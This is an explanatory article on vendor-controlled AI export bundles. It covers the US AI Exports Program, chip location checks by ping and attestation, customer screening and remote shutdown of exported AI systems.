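# Vendor-controlled AI export bundles as a means of monitoring use abroad

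## What is a vendor-controlled AI export bundle?

A vendor-controlled AI export bundle is a complete artificial intelligence system that a company supplies to a foreign customer as one product and continues to run, or at least supervise, after delivery. The bundle includes every layer of the AI stack: chips and the servers that house them, the networks that connect the servers, the cloud software that allocates their computing power, the models, and the applications that people use.

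Companies currently sell the layers separately. A country with a lead in AI could instead allow exports only of whole systems that remain under the vendor's control. The vendor, and through it the vendor's government, might then be able to monitor how foreign customers use the systems, switch the systems off, or enforce safety rules. The United States, home to the leading makers of AI chips and models, has promoted "full-stack" export packages since July 2025. But its programme does not require vendors to keep control of what they export, and companies can still sell chips or models separately.

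### Where ordinary export control stops

Governments control sensitive exports mainly through licences. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues them for goods and software with both civilian and military uses, including advanced AI chips. The State Department issues them for arms. An exporter has to work out what the item is, which country it is going to, who will ultimately receive it (the end user) and what they will do with it (the end use). These facts determine whether the sale needs a licence and whether BIS will grant one, sometimes with conditions.

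All of this happens before shipment, but the customer's legal obligations continue afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), for instance, covers reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers inside a country, as well as exports from the United States. But legal authority over a server abroad has little effect without knowledge of how the server is being used, and an ordinary sale gives the exporter no routine way of finding out. The customer may have resold the machine, lent it or put it to another use. BIS can demand paperwork and send inspectors, but beyond that it depends largely on what other people tell it. In practice, therefore, control normally ends at delivery.

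Computing is unusual among strategic goods because a vendor can supply it without handing anything over. A customer can rent time on a chip or query a model that stays in the vendor's building. The customer benefits only while the vendor provides the service, so the vendor has a continuing opportunity to monitor use and to cut it off. Renting also lets buyers get around a ban on chip sales, which is why BIS wrote the remote-access rule.

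### Three decisions, often confused

Talk of "full-stack exports" tends to run together three decisions that a vendor or a government can make separately.

One choice is whether to sell the layers together. A vendor may combine chips, cloud software and a model only because the buyer wants a single contract and a single support contact. A turnkey data centre that the buyer owns outright from handover is a bundle in this sense, even though it gives the vendor no control.

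Bundles also differ in whether customers can buy the layers separately. If they can't, they have to buy the whole bundle to get the part they want, which competition lawyers call tying.

A vendor can keep control after the sale without selling a bundle. A company that sells only access to one model over the internet can record the requests it receives and close any account.

Vendor control makes monitoring possible. Refusing to sell the layers separately affects who is monitored, because customers with something to hide will buy an unsupervised product if they can, leaving the vendor to monitor mostly customers who raised no concerns. Bundling itself probably contributes least. A vendor that runs several layers can check one against another by comparing the name on a cloud account with the load on the chips and the requests that reach the model. This works only if one company runs all those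 layers or several companies agree to pool their records.

### Five forms of delivery

In practice, control depends on who physically holds the hardware, who has the administrator accounts (logins for installing software, changing settings and shutting a machine down), and who keeps the logs (records of who used the system, when and for what). The table lists five typical arrangements, from most to least vendor control. Contracts vary, so the entries describe the usual case.

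| Form of delivery | Who holds the hardware | Who holds the administrator accounts | Who holds the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reached through the vendor's own cloud | Vendor, or a cloud company it rents from | Vendor | Vendor; the customer has only its own copies |
| Vendor-run data centre in the importing country | Vendor, on the host state's territory | Vendor | Vendor, subject to local law |
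| Vendor-managed racks on the customer's premises | Customer has possession; the vendor may keep ownership | Vendor, over a network link | Vendor has the management records; the customer may keep records of its own work |
| Customer-run chips that report to the vendor | Customer | Customer | Customer; the vendor receives selected measurements |
| Outright sale, or open weights | Customer | Customer | Customer |

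When a model runs in the vendor's own cloud, the customer receives only its answers. Even then, "the vendor" may be two firms, because a model's developer may rent machines from a cloud company or let that company resell the model. In that case, the firm that knows who the customer is may not be the firm that built the safeguards.

When the vendor runs a data centre in the importing country, it keeps control of the accounts and logs, but the machines are within reach of that country's police and courts. The host government could demand entry, order local staff to produce records, or cut the power. In 2025, American companies already directly operated more than a quarter of the AI data centres outside the United States, according to *America's AI Exports Program*, a response to a Commerce consultation from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

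IFP makes the plainest case for these two forms. An American company that operates the cloud can check who its customers are, record basic patterns of computer use and revoke access. Direct chip sales "surrender both visibility and control the moment hardware crosses borders". IFP therefore wants the government to favour American-run cloud services for countries that are not close allies. Its argument is based on what cloud operators can do, and it gives no figures for how much misuse they have caught. Records of basic patterns are also limited, since a record that a customer ran a thousand chips for a month does not show what the customer was making.

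Some arrangements fall between cloud access and outright sale. Some vendors install racks in the customer's own building and manage them over a network, as Amazon does with Outposts. The vendor keeps the administrator accounts, but the customer's staff have physical access to the machines and can unplug the cable through which the vendor manages them. In another arrangement, which gives the vendor less control, the customer owns and runs the chips, and software sends measurements back to the manufacturer. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, offers such a service, called Fleet Intelligence. The vendor may learn from these measurements that something is wrong, but the service gives it no power to intervene.

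Outright sale is in the bottom row of the table, and the equivalent for models is releasing open weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how a model behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable chips can run a copy, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

A single bundle can mix these forms. A customer might own its chips but have access to the best model only through the vendor's cloud. Or it might rent vendor-run machines and load an open-weight model onto them. The vendor could then cut off access to the machines, but the customer could run the same model elsewhere. The term "vendor-controlled" therefore applies layer by layer, depending on whether the vendor could cut off the customer's access to each one.

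Confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects data while a chip is processing it, keeps the operator from reading the customer's data. IFP recommends it for buyers who worry about privacy, and it may well reassure them. But it also means that a vendor could own the building, the servers and the administrator accounts and still be unable to read the customer's work.

### Structured access

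The reasoning behind the upper rows of the table is known in AI governance as structured access, which Toby Shevlane set out in a 2022 book chapter of that title. Until then, researchers had mostly argued about whether a laboratory should release a model's code and weights or withhold them. Shevlane pointed out that a model is a tool as well as information, and that people can use a tool without getting a copy. OpenAI had been offering GPT-3 in that way since 2020.

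Under structured access, the developer must limit what users can do with the system and stop them from getting round those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane argued that cloud delivery is better for both purposes than software on the user's own hardware, because a user who holds the files can alter them.

The export bundle extends this idea considerably, from the model to the whole stack and from individual users to foreign companies and states. A developer that turns away a suspicious user loses one subscription, and the user has little recourse, but a foreign government with a data centre on its territory has regulators, courts and rival suppliers. Hardware is also more general than a model, so a developer can tightly control its own model and still learn nothing about what else a customer runs on chips the customer owns.

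### The American AI Exports Program

The closest thing to an official bundle policy began with Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. A summary by the law firm Steptoe, *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, describes the order's full-stack package as including hardware such as chips and servers, software including models and security systems, data pipelines and labelling, and services such as cloud and networking. In October 2025 Commerce asked for public comments in the Federal Register (2025) on matters including the makeup of the stack and the "business and operational models" of the companies that would sell it. IFP complained at this stage that the order left "deployment" undefined, an ambiguity central to vendor control because the term could mean selling hardware to foreigners,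 providing them with an American-run cloud service, or both.

Commerce published its call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026) on 10 April. It invited groups of companies, which it calls consortia, to offer packages with five layers:

1. AI hardware and related infrastructure, including cloud services and networking
2. data pipelines and labelling systems
3. AI models and systems
4. security for those models and systems
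5. applications for particular sectors or tasks

An American company has to lead each consortium. American content should make up at least 51 percent of the hardware by value, though Commerce can make exceptions. Firms from "countries of concern", a statutory group that includes China, may not be members, subcontractors or local partners.

Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports Program* (2026). Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), which cites the department's announcement. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The sellers can expect faster export-control reviews, help from officials dealing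 with foreign governments, and priority referrals for federal financing.

The "SI" in that headline stands for "super intelligence", which US officials have used in place of "artificial intelligence" since Executive Order 14434. Only the wording changed, so an "SI semiconductor" in a BIS rule is an AI chip. In April the office that received the applications was the National AI Center. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) now presents it as the gateway for exporting "U.S. SI technologies".

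### What the programme requires on end use and control

Under the Federal Register notice, applicants must tell Commerce in advance which items, destinations, end uses, end users and technical features might trigger export controls, and must describe their compliance programme. But these are standing packages without a named buyer, so Commerce accepts preliminary information that leaves out the end user. It also weighs end-use and end-user risks when deciding whether a package serves the national interest. The American AI Exports Program's *FAQs* give one example of a reason for refusal, which concerns the seller: people associated with a consortium member are under criminal investigation or indictment over export-control compliance.

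Applicants must also explain who will build, own, operate, deliver and support the package, including any cloud or managed-service arrangements. Commerce could use the answers to favor packages that an American vendor continues to operate, but the notice does not commit it to do so. The notice also does not require a consortium to keep the administrator accounts, report on customers' use after delivery, or retain the power to suspend service. The security measures that a consortium must describe protect the package's software and AI systems, but a customer could still use a secure system for a purpose that the US government opposes.

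Some of the terms allow control to pass to the buyer's side. Local partners may handle deployment and maintenance, and the applicant usually does not have to name them. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" may supply the main hardware or the models for a package in its home country. Open-weight models are also eligible. One from a European developer, for example, can qualify if a suitable American firm provides the deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. The customer would have a service contract with that firm and could keep the model after the contract ended.

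Companies can also still sell the layers separately. A consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but the notice allows any single deal to use only some of them. Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering the full stack, as Stan reported. Commerce expressly remains free to help American companies outside the programme. Designation gives a consortium no immunity from antitrust law, so members that agreed to refuse separate sales would face legal risk.

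Large chip deals have gone ahead in the meantime. In late November, Commerce announced an agreement to allow the export of tens of billions of dollars of advanced semiconductors to Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) calls the agreement an "SI Partnership". Any conditions on who operates the chips would come from the agreement or the export licence. The same is true of deals inside the programme, since every sale must still comply with the ordinary export rules. A government that wanted vendor control would therefore have to write it into the agreement or the licence.

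Individual companies may keep control anyway because it suits their business. The package from Salesforce, a business-software company, runs on its own cloud architecture on US infrastructure, and the package's AI agents use models from Salesforce and other firms. Based on that description, it belongs near the top of the table. Salesforce also sells software as a service to American customers, so the export programme is not the reason it works this way.

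### The case for the programme, and a criticism

Officials defend the programme mainly as a way to compete for markets. According to the April notice, it is meant to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also cited national security and closer ties with allies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke of sharing "a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world". The word "sovereign" fits poorly, because buyers generally use it to mean a system they control themselves, and an American vendor can switch this one off.

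CyberScoop quotes the White House's aim that American "standards, and governance models" should spread worldwide along with the technology, which hints at a wider ambition. A vendor that ran the systems could in principle enforce such standards. But the call for proposals is much narrower and requires only that packages meet American cybersecurity standards or comparable ones.

In June 2026, five months before the first selections, Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil criticised the programme in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. They argued that the administration must treat it as economic statecraft, not as a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. This matters for vendor control because a government can ask a company to keep logs, or to retain a means of shutting a system down, in return for something the company could not otherwise get. The government has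 little to offer a company that would have made the deal anyway.

How much the government can offer vendors in return is uncertain. IFP puts the combined funds of the two likely federal lenders at about $305 billion over six years, for projects of every kind. It expects the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone, so money is unlikely to sway the biggest vendors. Faster licensing might, at least for sales to countries where chips need a licence. IFP had urged Commerce to set baseline safeguards, including customer verification and measures against chip smuggling, for any package that gives foreigners direct access to large amounts of computing power. In the April notice, Commerce instead left each consortium to describe its own compliance programme.

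## What can the vendor see after the sale?

A vendor that wants to monitor an exported system needs to know where its chips are, who is using them and what for. Each of these requires different evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likewise separates checks on end-location, end-user and end-use. It counts a method as verification only if the method can show "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has broken export controls.

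Vendors can get fairly close to that standard for location if the chip stays connected. They know much less about users. What they can learn about use depends largely on whether they run the model or only the machines.

### Locating a chip by its reply time

A vendor that operates its own data centre already knows where the chips are, but a customer who holds the hardware could move it. GPS is a poor way to track the chips, because its signals often fail to get through data centre walls and, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, smugglers could fake them. Most proposals instead rely on "pings", short messages that one computer sends to another to time the reply.

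The operator of a ping-based system first sets up "landmark" servers at known places around the world. A check then has five steps:

1. A landmark server generates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key in its hardware and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that particular chip.
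4. The server repeats the exchange many times and keeps the fastest reply, since congestion on the network can only add time.
5. The operator converts the fastest time into a maximum distance and compares it with the chip's authorised location.

The conversion uses the speed of light in optical fibre, which is about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. The signal has to travel out and back, so

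maximum distance = (round-trip time × 200,000 km per second) ÷ 2.

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables do not run in straight lines and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a cautious operator might allow for a smuggler using a radio link and raise the limit to 1,500 km.

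A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away, but it may also mean that the network is busy, the route is roundabout, or the customer delayed the answer on purpose. If a chip takes 80 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, the operator can't confirm that the chip is in Singapore, but can't conclude that it is in China either. In practice, the rules would therefore have to make owners responsible for producing a fast reply and treat repeated failure as a reason to investigate.

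A timed reply is more useful the farther the landmark is from China. Hainan, the island province in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a Singapore landmark rules out Hainan and anywhere farther away. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out China, and the chip's own computing time would use up part of that. The operator could place the landmark very close to the data centre, or use several landmarks to narrow the location, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

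### What attestation adds

Timing alone shows only that some device near the landmark answered. A smuggler could send the AI chip to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer the pings.

Attestation, a cryptographic statement by a device about its identity and software, prevents this trick. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and records a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to forge one. The chip must sign a new random number each time, so the decoy cannot store signatures in advance. It would have to forward the number to the real chip, and the resulting delay would be detectable.

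The signed statement can also cover the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. At startup, the chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the firmware, which the verifier compares with the fingerprint of the approved version. If they differ, someone has changed the code. A match shows the replies come from genuine firmware but gives no information about the programs the customer runs on top.

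Much of this exists already. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) notes that advanced chips already support remote attestation and that developers have demonstrated timing checks on Nvidia's H100. Attestation depends on a secret key, which someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel therefore propose identifying each chip by physical peculiarities of its hardware, and they achieved up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

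### Costs, limits and the choice of operator

*Tracking AI Chips*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in September 2026, compares the main ways to track chips for export enforcement. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They preferred pings and physical inspections to other kinds of geolocation, inventory software, and inspections by mail or video.

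Pings are cheaper than visits and scale better to large numbers of chips, but only an inspector can open a rack and count what is inside. CSET therefore recommends a central ping system with a small number of inspections to follow up leads.

CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". An earlier IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), estimated more optimistically that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Landmark servers are cheap, but a national scheme would also need a register of chips, changes to customers' systems and people to investigate when a chip stops responding. These could easily cost more than the servers.

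Investigators may be the scarcest resource for location checks. A chip can respond only while it is switched on and connected, so a smuggled chip will probably just stop responding. Chips also stop responding when they break, are put in storage, or are at a site that loses its connection. If a scheme covered a million chips and 1 percent of them dropped out each year for innocent reasons, investigators would have 10,000 such cases a year to sort through. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as extremely short of resources. CSET expects location checks to help by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, but warns that their significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

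CSET wants regulators to begin by letting each responsible company choose and test a method. After a trial period, BIS could require the methods that had worked best or leave the choice open. CSET also wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after the chip changes hands, because a company that resells a server has little reason to keep track of it and the buyer may be the smuggler. That organisation could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party.

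CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This complicates the idea of vendor control, because a vendor that discovers diversion may lose a customer and may also have to admit that its own screening failed. A company selling the whole AI stack has more revenue at stake with each customer than a chipmaker does. But it also has the network links and the records, so excluding it altogether would waste information. A sensible division might be for the vendor to run the system it sold while someone else runs the location checks and receives the results directly.

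### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's existing tool, Fleet Intelligence, gives the vendor a larger role than CSET recommends. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 and made it generally available for free the following May, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Nvidia designed it at least partly for maintenance, so that companies with thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip Nvidia makes) can find the ones that are overheating or failing.

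A small program on the customer's servers collects data on the GPUs' health, integrity and inventory. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a service that combines these data with communication delays and other measurements to estimate the equipment's location. Customers can use the service to view their whole fleet, monitor its health and confirm cryptographically that the GPUs are genuine and unaltered.

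The customer keeps a lot of control over this monitoring. Nvidia originally offered the tool as an option, and it runs on machines that the customer administers. It is also open source, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), so customers can inspect what it does, which should reassure honest ones. But a company with the administrator accounts could leave the tool off some servers or block its connection, and Nvidia would notice only if it had a reliable list of the GPUs that should be reporting.

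Nvidia has started to make its Fleet Intelligence tool a condition of doing business. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it will require the tool for all neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The announcement describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits.

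The requirement gives customers a commercial reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly promise to use the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. A smuggler would want to avoid the tool, and could try to do so by buying through a company that does not call itself a cloud provider, since the new requirement covers only neoclouds.

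Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It sells millions of such chips each year, so most are still outside the system. The company also says it will keep visiting customers' sites after shipment, as it did when it audited the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which would also cover reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable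 verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, as far as practicable with techniques available when the Act becomes law.

That version does not require pings. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. If Commerce chose a weak mechanism, the government could end up relying on companies' own statements about where their chips are, one of the options listed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

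The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this chip bill has good prospects if it stays in the defence bill's final text.

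The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's own representatives reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about the claim. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence of feasibility than Foster's recollection, because it already estimates locations from communication delays. The industry still has a point about testing, since nobody has run such a system across millions of chips whose owners include people trying to cheat it.

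Other critics worry about surveillance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that ping software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not reveal models, data or computations. It adds that the Act does not require kill switches, and that chip operators already record more intrusive information, including each GPU's power use and temperature. This is a good answer on privacy, but it also means that vendors and governments would learn almost nothing new under the Act about what customers do with their chips.

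Some data centres have no outside connection, so pings cannot reach them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund mentions on-site audits as an option for these sites. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, which would give an owner time to move incriminating chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also considers a year too long to wait. The delay is easier to defend than advance notice of audits, because it would allow for the testing period that CSET wants before BIS settles on a method.

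The most serious objection is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Even a perfectly accurate ping would report the same location in both cases. Congress seems to have recognised this gap, since another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, addresses Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres. Enforcing such a rule requires knowing who is renting the chips.

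### Who is using the chips?

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* (Lennart Heim and Janet Egan, 2023) compares selling chips with renting them out. A seller's best chance to check a buyer comes before delivery, whereas a cloud company can repeat its checks for as long as the customer rents. The cloud company also keeps receiving information through billing, payments and logins.

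In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a basic identity check for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses from which it connected. A provider can compare these details with company registers and lists of sanctioned firms, ask who owns the company, and look for inconsistencies, such as a customer that claims to be Malaysian but pays from an account in Hong Kong.

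The size of the order also helps, because few companies rent thousands of advanced chips at once, while small customers are numerous and hard to check closely. In a separate 2023 paper, Egan and Heim proposed focusing "know your customer" checks, like those banks do, on the largest users of computing power. A newly registered company with no known products that wants 10,000 GPUs deserves a thorough investigation, and a provider can afford one for a contract of that size.

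These checks can establish that a company exists, that it paid, and that someone logged in with its credentials. They are much weaker at establishing who benefits. A front company can have genuine papers and a real office, and its staff can connect through a local network on behalf of engineers elsewhere. The customer may also resell its computing time.

Resale is common in the cloud business, which makes monitoring harder. A chipmaker may sell to a server manufacturer, which supplies a neocloud, which rents machines to a software company with customers of its own. Each company mostly knows only its direct customers. The health and inventory data that Fleet Intelligence collects can show Nvidia that a neocloud's GPUs are busy, but not which tenant is using them.

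A vendor that runs the cloud service itself is closer to the user, but if it sells the bundle to a foreign telecoms company or government agency, that one customer may serve thousands of users. The vendor then sees a single large account unless the contract requires the customer to share its own records.

More checking also takes up honest customers' time. Rudometkin complained to Martin that clients in Malaysia who had already passed screening and background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the new BIS rules. He accepted that extra safeguards could weed out bad actors, but worried about vilifying a whole region.

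### What are they using them for?

Even a vendor that knows its customer may see only external signs of the customer's work. The simplest is the bill, which sets an upper limit on how much computing the customer could have done.

Take a customer that rents 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days. Each chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training, and 30 days is about 2.6 million seconds. The ceiling is therefore

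1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million = 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Large training runs often achieve around 40 percent of the theoretical maximum, which brings the likely total down to about 10²⁴ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵. This customer could not have trained a model of that size from scratch in a month on those machines. But it might have done so by renting from ten providers at once, and no single provider's billing records would show it.

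Power and network data can help the vendor distinguish training a model from serving it to users. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly compute and exchange results in step, so traffic between them is heavy and their power use tends to rise and fall together. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that these swings could reach tens of megawatts across a data centre. When a company serves a finished model, requests arrive at irregular times and the load usually varies with the time of day where the users are.

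An operator with all these records can often tell training from serving and estimate the scale of each. Reinforcement learning has made the distinction less clear. In this kind of training, a model produces large numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well, so for much of the run the chips do the same work as when serving users. A customer could also add useless computation to disguise a training run, though it would have to pay for the extra chip time.

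None of these measurements shows what the chips are being used for. A company might train one language model to summarise medical notes and another to sort intercepted messages, with the same number of chips and the same pattern of power use. To tell them apart, a vendor needs to see the training data, the finished model, or users' prompts and the model's replies.

A vendor that runs the model receives the prompts and outputs, so it can see that a user has asked for help breaking into a network or uploaded photographs of faces to match. This is the most direct evidence of use, but it can be misleading. Security engineers and criminals ask similar questions, and a careful user can split a project into harmless-looking requests across several accounts. The evidence also covers only the vendor's own model. If the customer runs an open-weight model on the same machines, the vendor has only billing,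 power and traffic data to go on.

Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way across the internet, but a company that runs the model for customers has to decrypt the prompt to produce an answer. When customers run their own model on rented machines, the cloud company doesn't need to decrypt their prompts. It might be technically able to look inside the machines' memory, but contracts generally forbid that, and confidential computing is designed to prevent it.

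Attestation offers a possible compromise. A confidential machine can sign a statement listing the software it has loaded while keeping its data secret. A vendor could in principle require customers to load only approved software, including a program that screens or records certain requests. The vendor would then know that the program was in place without reading everything that passed through it. Customers would have to agree to this, and the vendor would learn only what the program could detect.

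Even when the vendor can read prompts and outputs, privacy terms can prevent it from keeping them as evidence. Some business customers negotiate contracts under which the model company retains neither. Automated filters can still examine each request as it arrives. But suspicious use may become apparent only over weeks, through a tip-off or a pattern across several accounts, and by then the company no longer has the earlier prompts and outputs to review.

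The vendor sees least at a disconnected site. Google, for example, sells an "air-gapped" version of its cloud that runs on the customer's premises with no link to Google or the public internet. Such a site sends out no pings, power readings or prompts, so the vendor has to rely on inspections, on any staff it has in the building, or on logs that the customer agrees to hand over when collecting software updates. Militaries and intelligence agencies are among the most likely buyers of these systems, and theirs is probably the AI use an exporting government would most want to monitor.

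## Can the vendor switch the system off from a distance?

A vendor can switch off anything it runs for the customer, often within minutes. Chips that the customer holds are much harder to stop. Nvidia says its GPUs have no feature for disabling them remotely, and designs that would add one are still proposals and early prototypes.

The vendor could stop a system in four main ways: closing the customer's cloud account, withholding updates and support, letting a licence on the device run out, or sending the hardware a command to stop. These methods differ most in what happens when the vendor loses contact with the system. A customer can avoid a stop command by disconnecting the hardware from the network, but disconnecting from a cloud service cuts off the customer's own access.

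| Mechanism | What it needs | How fast it acts | What happens if contact is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a cloud account | Vendor control of the servers or the model; no help from the customer | Minutes to hours | The customer loses the service at once |
| Withholding updates and support | A customer that depends on the vendor for patches, parts or engineers | Months or years | The system keeps running and slowly falls behind |
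| Letting a licence expire on the device | A secure processor or protected firmware, and some way to deliver renewals | When the current licence runs out | The system runs until the licence expires, then stops or slows down |
| Sending a stop command | A live connection and hardware built to obey | Seconds to minutes | The system keeps running |

### Closing an account

On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, because Russia's Rosneft owns 49 percent of it. Four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services. Nayara complained to the Delhi High Court that it had paid for its licences in full and had lost access to its own data, and Microsoft restored the services on 30 July. The shutdown was technically easy, but it lasted only about a week in this case, where the customer could go to court.

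A vendor can also cut off one person's access. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the following month that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both statements could be true if only Khan lost access. It is still disputed whether Microsoft or the court cut him off.

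Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is a closer comparison for exported equipment, because its customers own their terminals but can't use them without the company's satellites. In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam compounds in Myanmar. Journalists had reported months earlier that the compounds were using Starlink, so the delay came from identifying the terminals and deciding to act rather than from disabling them.

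SpaceX took a stricter approach in Ukraine in February 2026, after Russian forces had begun using its terminals at the front and on drones. It worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to draw up a list of approved terminals and blocked all others in the country. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said on 5 February that the Russian terminals no longer worked, and Russian military bloggers complained about lost connections. SpaceX did not have to find each offending terminal, as it would with a list of banned ones, but lawful users had to register theirs. Ukrainians who had not yet done so could lose service too.

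A vendor could apply either kind of list to an AI model that it runs in its own cloud. Neither list would stop a chip that the customer owns, because a chip, unlike a satellite terminal, can work without a network.

A vendor that runs a data centre abroad could only partly disable it from a distance. The vendor could close every account and delete the encryption keys, which would make the stored models and data unreadable. But if the host government seized the building, its engineers could wipe the servers, install their own software and use the chips again.

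### Withholding updates and support

A vendor can always stop sending new software, security patches, replacement parts and engineers. This needs no special hardware, and the customer can't block it. But it works slowly, because the customer can keep using the last version it received, much as an air force can fly exported aircraft for years after losing its supply of spare parts.

Large training clusters would be affected first. In its Llama 3 paper, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, nearly eight a day. Meta's software handled most restarts automatically, so a skilled customer could keep a cluster running for a while but would gradually run short of working parts. A government agency that runs a finished model on a few dozen chips might notice little for years.

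Withholding security patches can also hurt the vendor, because if its own model is on the customer's machines, every unpatched flaw gives thieves another chance to steal the weights.

### Sending a stop command

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, in occupied southern Ukraine. CNN reported on 1 May that they had moved some of it more than 1,100 km to Chechnya, where they found that someone had locked the combine harvesters remotely. CNN's source said the thieves had found consultants who were trying to bypass the lock, and that even the spare parts would be worth money. A remote lock stops thieves from using a machine only if the machine still receives the signal and they can't bypass the lock.

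The Dutch company ASML reportedly has a similar power over much more valuable equipment. Its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan depends on them. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable the machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. ASML is not publicly known to have used this power. The machines also need frequent servicing by ASML, far more than AI chips need from their manufacturer, so an invader that blocked the shutdown command would still have trouble keeping them running.

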